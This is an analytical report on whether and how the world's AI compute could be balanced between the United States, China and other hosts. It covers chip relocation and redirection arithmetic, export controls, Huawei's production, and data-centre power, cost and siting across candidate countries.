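If the United States keeps 72% in every case and the difference comes from third countries, the sums change for a US-led bloc that includes every country except China, but not for the United States as a single host.

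| China's share | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, moving | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Parity, building | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Parity, China's share of one year's new chips | 78% | 75% | 72% |
| Two to one, moving | 28% | 23% | 18% |
| Two to one, building | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Two to one, China's share of one year's new chips | 51% | 48% | 45% |

If the estimate of China's share is off by five percentage points, the amount of capacity to move also changes by five points. That is an eighth of the amount needed for parity, but more than a fifth of the amount needed for a two-to-one limit. The required share of new chips hardly changes, because a year's new chips add much more capacity than existed before. A government that relied on redirecting new chips could therefore begin before establishing how many chips China has.

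The American share matters more for the single-host calculations. If it were 75%, as in MUFG's figures, the United States would have to move 25% of the world's stock to reach one half, and could take 34% of a year's new chips instead of 36%. If it were 67%, the share of power capacity that Xie and colleagues found for 2024, it would have to move 17% and could take 39%. The results for the one-third limit are more sensitive to the American share. At 75%, the United States could take 7% of new chips, and the amount to build would be 125% of the stock. At 67%, those figures would be 12% and 101%.

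### How quickly a balance decays

A balance that governments reached once would not last by itself. Suppose a host starts with a share s₀ and receives a share f of all new chips. After a period in which the stock grows by a factor G, its share is

share = f + (s₀ − f) ÷ G

The host's share of the stock therefore moves toward its share of new chips, and the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.6 each year at the present pace. Suppose a one-off relocation brought the United States' share of the stock to one half or one third, and it then went back to receiving 78% of new chips. Suppose also that China reached parity with everyone else but then received only 4% of the world's new compute.

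| Starting position | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States at one half, then 78% of new chips | 61% | 67% | 74% |
| United States at one third, then 78% of new chips | 50% | 61% | 71% |
| China at one half, then 4% of new chips | 33% | 22% | 11% |

Moving 39% of the world's chips would therefore keep the US share below half for only about six months. Two years after the move, it would be back near its current level.

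The Chinese case represents an extreme outcome in which China receives a very large number of chips once and then has to rely on its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. Other Chinese designers add to Huawei's output, but other foreign designers add far more to Nvidia's, so it is probably generous to assume that China would produce 4% of the world's new compute. Even at 4%, China's share would fall back to about its present level within two years.

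Small differences in growth are much less harmful. If two sides start equal and one side's stock triples each year while the other's grows 2.5-fold, the ratio rises by a fifth a year and takes almost four years to reach two to one. Under the rule of thumb, the lead grows by less than a month a year. An agreement could tolerate differences of that size for a while and correct them later.

A balance would last longer if the world's stock of chips grew more slowly. If the stock grew 1.25-fold a year, and the United States started with half of it and received 78% of new chips, the US share would be 56% after one year and would take more than four years to reach 67%. But slower growth would also make a balance harder to create with new chips, so redirecting them is easiest while the stock is still growing quickly.

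### What a standing rule would need

A host already at its limit (s = t) may receive up to that same share of new chips, because the redirection formula becomes (tg − t) ÷ (g − 1), which equals t. A host at a limit of one half may receive up to half of the new chips, and a host at a limit of one third up to a third, however fast the stock grows. A host above its limit has to receive a share smaller than t until it reaches the limit, as the table on redirection shows.

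Under such a rule, there must also be enough hosts to take every new chip. With a limit of one third, three hosts must each be able to take a third of the world's new compute, or more hosts must each take less. The next two sections cover the factors that determine whether there are enough chips, sites and electricity for this.

Frequent checks are essential because a host at one half that secretly took 78% of new chips would reach a share of about 56% in three months and 67% in a year. An agreement that allowed three months to detect a violation could compensate with a lower limit, but the margin would have to be wide. To be sure of staying under one half after such a violation, a host would need to start at no more than about 42%. To stay under one third, it would need to start at no more than about 21%.

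More frequent reporting is possible. ChinaTalk notes that the US rule of November 2026 already lets exporters send chips without a licence to US-headquartered buyers in five countries, including Malaysia, if they report the shipments every month. But those reports go only to the US government, and a shared rule would need a body that other governments trusted.

That body could not rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales mostly span a factor of about two, so an inspector using this kind of data could miss a large violation. Counting chips at the factory would be more precise. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's customs method relies on almost all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan. An inspector there could record most new chips before they went to server factories in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. The inspector would still have to follow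 them to their destinations, and would need separate access to Chinese factories.

The balance would also depend on how capacity is measured. Nvidia's Blackwell family made up 50% of the world's peak computing speed in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to run AI agents, by Epoch AI's index. A host that took its permitted half of new H100e entirely in the newest chips could therefore end up with much more than half of the capacity to run agents. The index is imperfect, since one test found that a leading Nvidia chip ran at only about half the speed the index predicted. A rule requiring each host to receive a similar mix of chips could avoid part of this measurement problem.

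Limits on single hosts would not restrain a bloc. To keep the two-to-one ratio between a US-led bloc and China, the agreement would need to set a minimum for China, which would have to receive at least a third of the world's new compute every year. Huawei and the other Chinese designers could supply only a small part of that. American chip designers would have to sell China most of the rest, and each sale of their most advanced chips now needs a licence from the US government.

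## Relocating installed chips and redirecting new ones

To bring the United States down to half of the world's AI compute, companies could move 22% of the installed stock abroad, or they could send American sites 36% of a year's new chips instead of 78%. Trucks and cargo planes could move the installed equipment within months if buildings were ready to receive it. Redirecting new chips requires no dismantling, but annual production is limited, so each chip sent elsewhere leaves one fewer for American buyers.

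### Moving a rack

A 72-chip rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation weighs about 1.4 tonnes. To move one, technicians would have to copy off the data, shut the rack down, drain the coolant and disconnect the power and network cables. The receiving site would need a floor that can bear the weight, more than 100 kilowatts of power per rack, and a liquid-cooling system. Few buildings designed for air-cooled servers have all of these, so the receiving sites would have to be new or heavily refitted.

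Moving each rack in one piece preserves the fast connections between its chips. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that a Blackwell chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to other chips in its rack, but only about 100 to chips outside it. The slower network between racks has to be rebuilt with new fibre and switches. Without it, the racks could still serve customers, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Google's TPUs would be harder to move, because Google links up to 9,216 of them in one system through optical switches.

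Relocated chips would probably be out of use for at least as long as new chips take to go from sale to service, which is several months according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If 22% of the world's stock went offline for three months, new chips equal to 27% of the original stock would arrive in that time at the recent growth rate, so the world total would not fall. American capacity would end the three months about where it started, instead of growing by almost 30%.

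Relocated chips would also lose importance quickly. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figures are controversial, but a chip can stop being a good choice for frontier training long before it stops working. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, Blackwell, so a host with limited electricity would rather use that electricity for Rubin chips. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the relocated 22% would be less than 9% of the total a year later.

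Owners could instead sell used chips to foreign buyers, but they would probably recover only part of what they paid. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the H100's original price at about $44,000. Nvidia's newer B300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second and costs roughly $40,000. A buyer who cared only about speed would therefore pay at most about $16,000 for a used H100, though a shortage of new chips could push the price higher. A large legal trade in used chips would also give smugglers more chances to divert chips.

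### How many racks would have to move

The B300 is the best unit for this calculation. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Each B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e.

| Amount to move | H100e | B300 chips | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To one half, January 2026 stock | 3.3 million | 1.3 million | 18,000 |
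| To one third, January 2026 stock | 5.8 million | 2.3 million | 32,000 |
| To one half, January 2027 stock (projected) | 8.6 million | 3.4 million | 47,000 |
| To one third, January 2027 stock (projected) | 15.1 million | 6.0 million | 83,000 |

The 18,000 racks in the first row would weigh about 25,000 tonnes, which a cargo plane carrying 100 tonnes could move in about 250 flights. Even the 83,000 racks in the last row would need fewer than 1,200 flights. An actual move would involve more equipment, because much of the installed stock is older. If all the chips were H100s, the first row would require moving 3.3 million of them, in more than 400,000 eight-chip servers.

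These amounts are small compared with the industry's output. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the roughly 4.5 million shipped by the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Moving 3.3 million H100e would mean reshipping the equivalent of about ten weeks of the five designers' output, and reaching one third would take about seventeen weeks' worth.

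Epoch AI's later count of around 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would raise the 3.3 million to 4.4 million, a full quarter's output. The two counts differ by about the shipments of the last quarter of 2025, which suggests that the earlier count of 15 million stopped before that quarter. The projection of 39 million for January 2027 is probably low too, since Nvidia alone was on course to ship 23 million H100e in 2026.

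### Why a redirected chip is a chip taken from someone else

An AI chip needs three components that few companies can make. Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic, the part that does the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic quickly. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each component goes to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

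Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. As TSMC expanded that capacity, memory became the bottleneck. The four designers used almost all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them.

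Advanced logic was less of a problem, because the four designers used only about 11% of the most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025. The same production lines make chips for phones and personal computers, so AI companies could get more capacity by outbidding other customers. This will become harder as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and take up more of its capacity.

Chip output can rise somewhat if designers put less memory on each chip. Nvidia, for example, is considering versions of its planned Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 gigabytes, down from the terabyte first reported. Memory makers are building new factories, but these take years. Within a single year, a government that wants more chips in one country has to accept fewer in another.

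Balancing would therefore reduce American buyers' growth but not eliminate it. Under a limit of one half, American sites would receive 23 million new H100e in 2027, still more than the roughly 19 million in the same projection for 2026.

Strong demand would protect the chip designers. When the US government restricted sales to data centres serving Chinese firms in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the next year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the backlog of orders for newer chips meant the rules would not reduce revenue at all. Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, but a shortage of memory makes her claim plausible.

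### Who decides where chips go

Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and they first choose where to install the chips they buy. The US government then decides whether a chip may go to a particular country or customer.

The November 2026 rule on remote access still lets American companies supply data centres in allied countries. But if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the government presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use, such as renting large amounts of compute to a Chinese firm, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also tightens controls on factories that print and package chips, National Law Review reports, and formally cancels an earlier system that sorted countries into tiers.

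These powers let Washington refuse a shipment but not order a company to build in Norway instead of Texas. To cut the American share of new chips from 78% to 36%, the government would need to limit how many chips companies install at home or persuade them to install more abroad. American export policy has so far aimed to protect domestic supply, as the rules on sales to China show.

### The H200 sales to China

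The H200 is an older Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so each one counts as one H100e. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) included independent testing in the United States and a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country on their way to China.

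Two of the conditions bear directly on the balance of compute. The first required exporters to show that the sales would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* presents its estimates as a way to check this by converting chip sales into the memory, packaging and logic they use. Memory is so scarce that almost any large sale would have trouble passing a strict version of this test. The second limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. A cap like this on all new chips would allow a two-to-one ratio, but this one covered only older chips.

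By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). No chips had arrived, because the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Some were delivered later, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. By November, Reuters reported, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission to enter the mainland.

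Nvidia then stopped the shipments. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October. At $20,000 or more per chip, that is at most 120,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the count of those chips is too high. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

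Transferring chips to China therefore needs both governments' consent. If all 600,000 had entered the mainland, they would have added about a sixth to the 3.6 million H100e that the Institute for Progress's figures imply were there in 2026.

### China's own production

Huawei makes about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, which matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's will provide only 0.88 million H100 equivalents of compute, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's compute, or about 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

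Most of those chips depend on memory that Huawei cannot easily replace. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM shortly before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. About half of the year's chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Only around 240,000 use Chinese HBM, mostly made by CXMT.

Epoch AI models several cases for the following years:

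| Case | Huawei's output in H100e | Relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 0.1 million | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth of Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

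The smuggling case is deliberately implausible, since the memory alone would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 case assumes that China's HBM wafer output grows 18-fold in four years.

More memory would not solve Huawei's problem, because its chips are falling further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory will rise from about 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so the manufacturer SMIC fits only about half as many transistors per unit area as TSMC does. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but its AI chips will not use this technique until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's are due to.

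### How far the estimates of Huawei's output could be wrong

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. You et al. prefer the higher estimate because it is much more detailed, and suggest that the government may have counted only chips made entirely in China. This would explain most of the difference, since Huawei relied heavily on foreign logic and memory that year. The lower figure is also close to the number of chips Epoch AI thinks Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support in 2026.

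The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, because a hundred times Huawei's 0.88 million H100e would be 88 million, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The claim makes sense only if Huawei starts from a much smaller output, such as what Chinese HBM alone could support.

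Others think China is doing much better. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China was "right behind us". A Huawei executive claimed that year that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Both had commercial reasons to say so. Blablová and Rahman found some support for Huang's view. Leading Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018, but only three times as fast by mid-2025. On a different measure, however, Nvidia's B300 was nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's newest chip in 2026. This was partly because Huawei made the new chip smaller, probably so that fewer would be defective.

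Huawei looks stronger when measured by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would reach about 3% of Nvidia's by 2028 on this measure, instead of 1%. Memory bandwidth matters because running models often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which can partly make up for each chip being weaker.

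Software, however, makes it harder to switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

The strongest reason for doubt is that China might overtake the United States after 2030. A participant in an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, argues that this could happen because China may master advanced lithography by then while American companies run short of electricity. Epoch AI also allows that Huawei may eventually catch up, but thinks this is unlikely by 2030.

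### What it would take for China to reach a third

Suppose China starts 2027 with 3.9 million H100e, 10% of a world stock of 39 million, and the world stock grows 2.6-fold during the year. To finish with a third, China would need about 34 million H100e, so it would have to add 30 million in twelve months. If Huawei makes 80% of Chinese output, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. They would have to raise that 27-fold in a year, or China would have to import more compute than Nvidia is likely to produce in all of 2026. The American licences for up to 750,000 H200s covered less than 3% of the 30 million.

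Waiting for Chinese chip production to grow would do little to balance computing capacity. In Epoch AI's most favourable case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which implies 15 to 22 million for all Chinese designers. Even if foreign production stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about 150 million a year, so China would make 9% to 13% of the world's new compute and its share of the stock would stay roughly the same.

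Even if every other country stopped adding compute in January 2027, China would need another 13.7 million H100e to hold a third of the total. That is about twelve years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate, so for at least the rest of this decade, China can reach a third only with foreign chips.

### Whether the United States should give up its lead

The Council on Foreign Relations argues against selling China even older chips. It says that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China could then, by the council's account, build some of the world's largest AI data centres, bring its models closer to American ones and compete with American cloud companies abroad. Epoch AI's forecasts support the council's claim about quantity, since Huawei would make only about a million H100e a year by 2028 with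 Chinese memory. A plan to give China a third of the world's compute would involve about ten times as many chips as the council warns about.

Huang and the Commerce Department have defended limited sales on commercial grounds. Huang argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports weakens that argument, because it suggests that China will support its own chipmakers whatever Washington allows. Both Huang and the department assume that the United States keeps its lead, so neither is arguing for balancing computing capacity across countries.

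The case for an agreed balance goes back to 1946, when Barnard, Oppenheimer and other consultants were willing to give up the American nuclear monopoly for one. Applied to chips, their reasoning is that a large lead gives rivals a motive for sabotage, theft or pressure on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. A large lead also leaves every other country exposed if a future American government seizes the data centres on its soil. The United States has already bargained with chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had to resume sales to China to get Chinese shipments of critical materials moving again.

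The case for a transfer depends largely on whether the American lead would last without an agreement. The 1946 consultants expected the monopoly to end within years, so giving it up early was a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, the United States could keep its advantage in compute until at least 2030, and would give up much more by transferring chips. But the United States also has the most to offer now, and China might promise more for chips than it would after building its own supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, so the threat to Taiwan gives Washington less reason to make concessions than it might seem.

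A transfer would be partly reversible. China could keep the chips it had received, but if the United States stopped supplying new ones and Chinese factories made 4% of the world's new compute, China's share would fall from one third to about 8% within two years. That might reassure American officials, but China's security would depend on Washington renewing the licences every year, so Chinese officials would probably want their own chip factories, or a guaranteed supply of memory, as part of any agreement.

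## Building data centres elsewhere: power, construction time and cost

Chips sent to new countries need buildings, cooling and electricity when they arrive. If American capacity stopped growing, other countries would have to add capacity equal to 44% of the world's present total to reduce the American share to one half, or 116% to reduce it to one third. These additions would need about 13 and 35 gigawatts of electric power. Other countries could probably find the electricity and money for the smaller addition, but most would need two to three years to open their first sites, and American companies would keep building in the meantime.

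### Gigawatts and dollars

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run. It multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, and then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The chips alone need about 12 gigawatts, close to the 10 gigawatts in the January 2026 baseline, which came from a slightly earlier count. If the other equipment only doubled the chips' power use, the total would be about 24 gigawatts, a fifth less.

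The capacity other countries would have to build also grows with the world total. Europe 2031 gives the present pace of growth as about 2.2-fold a year, at which the world would have 66 gigawatts by January 2027. Other countries would then have to build another 29 gigawatts to bring the US share down to one half, or 77 to bring it down to one third.

Cost estimates usually refer to IT power, which is the electricity that the computers can draw. Facility power also includes cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by about 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. With a middle value of 1.3, 13 gigawatts of facility power is about 10 gigawatts of IT power.

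Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $30 billion for chips and other computer hardware and $14 billion for the rest, mainly buildings, electrical systems and cooling.

| New capacity outside the United States | To reach one half | To reach one third |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 13 GW | 35 GW |
| IT power | 10 GW | 27 GW |
| Chips and other computer hardware | $305 billion | $800 billion |
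| Buildings, electrical systems and cooling | $140 billion | $375 billion |
| Total | About $450 billion | About $1.2 trillion |

Figures from the brokerage Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, imply a cost of a little over $30 billion per gigawatt. If Bernstein means facility power, this is close to Epoch AI's estimate, since $44 billion divided by 1.3 is $34 billion. Bernstein also puts mechanical and electrical systems at almost a third of spending, about the same share as the $14 billion in Epoch AI's estimate.

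The industry already spends on this scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centres in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, including about $670 billion by the biggest American technology companies. Reaching one half would cost a little under half a year's spending, and reaching one third a little more than a year's.

Most of this would not be extra spending. Chip supply is limited, so the chips that went to new hosts would otherwise go to American sites, at about the same price. The extra cost would be the difference between building abroad and building in the United States, plus the cost of any delay. If installed chips were moved instead, the new hosts would need buildings but no new chips. At $14 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the buildings would cost about $70 billion to reduce the American share to one half and $125 billion to reduce it to one third. American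 companies could fill the empty buildings at home with newer chips, unless an agreement stopped them.

The cost of owning and running a data centre differs less between countries than electricity prices do. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, mostly for hardware that wears out or becomes outdated. Its assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and computers running at 71% of capacity on average imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total.

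European electricity costs around $90 per megawatt-hour, compared with $48 in the United States, according to Grimm's essay *Building liberal compute*, which urges European governments to attract American data centres. That difference would add only about $0.3 billion a year to the cost of the same site. The lifespan of the hardware affects the cost far more. The annual cost would rise to about $13 billion if the hardware lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

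### The Carnegie model

In a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy compared the same modelled 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. They assumed that it uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, replaced every four years.

The model estimates the site's income over twelve years, subtracts construction, hardware, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes, and adds a value for the business at the end of that period. It assumes that customers pay about $10 an hour for one of Nvidia's GB200 units and use 70% of the capacity, and it discounts future income by about 6% a year. Income is the same in every country, so the rankings depend only on costs, taxes and construction time. Each country's result is the average of two cases, one where the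 owner waits for a grid connection and one where it generates power on site with gas turbines or engines until the connection is ready.

An American site is worth about $10 billion in this model. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay would reduce its value by $543 million, because a finished site earns nearly $200 million a month. Doubling the price of electricity would lower the value by $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks would lower it by $338 million. A 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it, would lower it by $172 million.

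A 100-megawatt data centre would take 22 months to go from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, before accounting for the war with Iran, and 24 months in the United States. It would take 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most other countries would take two to three years. These times exclude early planning and land permits, and each site would need about another year to reach full capacity.

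The construction time estimates are weaker outside the United States. Those for American sites are based on 20 large projects that Epoch AI tracks. Projects with their own power took, or were expected to take, an average of 13 months to open, and those on the grid 25 months. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because future projects will face longer queues. The 39-month estimate for a grid-connected site in India relies mainly on two projects by one company, Colt.

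The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with a site there worth 3.5% more than an American one. The United States is second, closely followed by Finland and Canada. India is fifth and Germany last. The differences near the top are small, and a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place, while building a year faster would lift India to second. Income could also matter more than location, since a site in a country where customers paid 5% more would be worth about 8.5% more.

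These results suggest that governments could pay companies to build in countries where building takes longer. If the cost of delay grows in proportion to size, a one-year delay on 10 gigawatts would cost companies about $55 billion, which is affordable next to the $450 billion for the sites. But compensation would not open the sites any sooner, and a balancing plan would depend on when they opened.

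To cut the United States' share of the world's compute to half within 2027, companies would have to redirect about 26 million H100e to other countries. At the Nusajaya campus's ratio of 1,200 H100e per megawatt, those chips would need about 22 gigawatts of IT power. Rubin chips would need less, but Europe 2031 projects that all of Europe will have only about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If governments agreed on a plan in early 2027, most of the new sites would open in 2029 or later. Companies would therefore need to start building years before the chips arrived, possibly before governments had finished negotiating.

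### Candidate hosts

Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power uses about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. New sites totalling 10 gigawatts would use about 72 terawatt-hours, and sites totalling 27 gigawatts about 190. These amounts equal 9% and 24% of the 800 terawatt-hours that the Gulf countries together generated in 2023, 4% and 10% of India's generation, and less than 1% and about 2% of China's. No candidate would have to host all the new sites, so the annual supply of electricity is a smaller problem than grid connections.

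Europe 2031 lists announced projects of at least a gigawatt outside Europe and forecasts each European country's total for 2031. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but they show roughly how much capacity companies and governments hope to build.

| Host | Months to first operation (Carnegie) | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| France | 24 to 36 | Almost 8 GW in total by 2031 |
| United Arab Emirates | 22, before the war | 5 GW |
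| India | 24 to 36 | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 40 | 4 GW |
| Canada | 24 to 36 | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | Not in the model | 3.5 GW |
| Norway | Not in the model | About 2 GW in total by 2031 |
| Japan | Not in the model | Projects of several hundred megawatts |

France has prepared more than most countries. The government has completed land permits for twelve sites, and four others near power stations offer almost immediate grid connections, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. France has announced €109 billion of investment commitments in AI. If France reached 8 gigawatts, it would still host only about 2% of the world's capacity in 2031.

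The Nordic countries have cheap, clean electricity and a cool climate. Finland handles several permits at once and has surplus wind power, although its transmission lines are congested. OpenAI plans up to 520 megawatts in northern Norway, where the company Nordkraft sells hydropower cheaply because the region has few other customers and weak lines to the rest of the country. Sites like this open quickly, but each uses up a local surplus. About twenty-five sites of that size would provide 13 gigawatts.

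Grimm notes that strict data and copyright laws make it difficult to train models in Europe, and expects American companies to use European sites mainly for inference. These laws matter less for the balance of computing capacity across countries than for business, because a government that seized chips in an emergency could probably ignore or change them.

Canada has hydroelectric power and ranks close to the United States in the Carnegie model. It is probably the easiest place for American companies to expand abroad, but new sites there would still count towards an American-led bloc.

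India generates more than twice as much electricity as the Gulf countries combined and added about 24 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, but it has difficulty moving the power. A transmission line between states typically takes 30 to 36 months to complete, and land disputes can add years. Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. The government offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a 100-megawatt site, about as much as opening a year earlier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think faster approvals would achieve the same result at a lower public cost.

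South Korea makes much of the memory in AI chips, but its grid is slow to expand. More than half of its power upgrades have run late in recent years, and one major line from the east coast to the capital is eight years behind schedule. Higher prices may make up for some of the delay, since customers there paid 23% more for rented chips in January 2026 than customers in most other countries in the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no publicly known major AI site operating in South Korea. This is hard to reconcile with the 4% of world AI electricity use that Xie and colleagues' data imply, unless much of the Korean figure comes from mixed-use sites. South Korea might therefore start from a lower base than that share suggests.

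Japan has a larger power system. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the expected electricity demand of six American companies' data centres in 2030 by each region's generation. The ratio is below 0.10 in Japan, Australia and Texas, and close to 0.5 in Ireland. But the study assumes that the companies expand by 15% to 35% a year, much more slowly than AI capacity has been growing, and the ratio does not measure whether power lines can reach a particular site. Japan probably has enough electricity for a few gigawatts of data centres, but the study doesn't show how soon a company could connect them. Japan and South Korea are also within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles.

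American companies would probably have to provide much of the capital for these sites, but their own funds are under strain. In June, Epoch AI expected spending by the five largest to exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter of 2026. Other investors could help. Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and an Emirati fund is already backing a French data-centre venture of more than $30 billion. A site with local owners would also be easier for the host country to run without American help.

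### The Gulf after the Iranian strikes

Before the Iran war, the Gulf looked like the best place to build outside the United States. Governments there can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, which is the main reason the Emirates rank first in the Carnegie model. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates together planned 8 to 10 gigawatts, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

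In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and disabled a third in Bahrain, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. World Economic Forum (2026) describes these as the first attacks on data centres in a war, and reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard later claimed to have hit an Oracle site in Dubai. Simanjuntak of the Asia Society reports that on 31 March the Guard warned it would treat 18 American companies in the Gulf as legitimate targets because it suspected them of supporting American intelligence. Iran has also threatened the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which American companies would operate.

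American ownership seems to have been a reason for the attacks. CSIS reports that Gulf governments are asking whether their alignment with the United States caused the threat instead of protecting them from it. If it did, a government that accepts American data centres to help balance the world's compute may also become a target of America's enemies. Local ownership might reduce that risk, though a large data centre could still attract attacks from its host's enemies.

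Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled how a short war and a long war would affect Emirati projects. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, building costs rise by 10%, and insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. An Emirati site would then be worth 1.7% less than an American one. A long war adds a year to construction and raises building costs by 20% and the insurance rate to 1%. The site would then be worth 7.8% less than the American one, and the Emirates would rank sixth.

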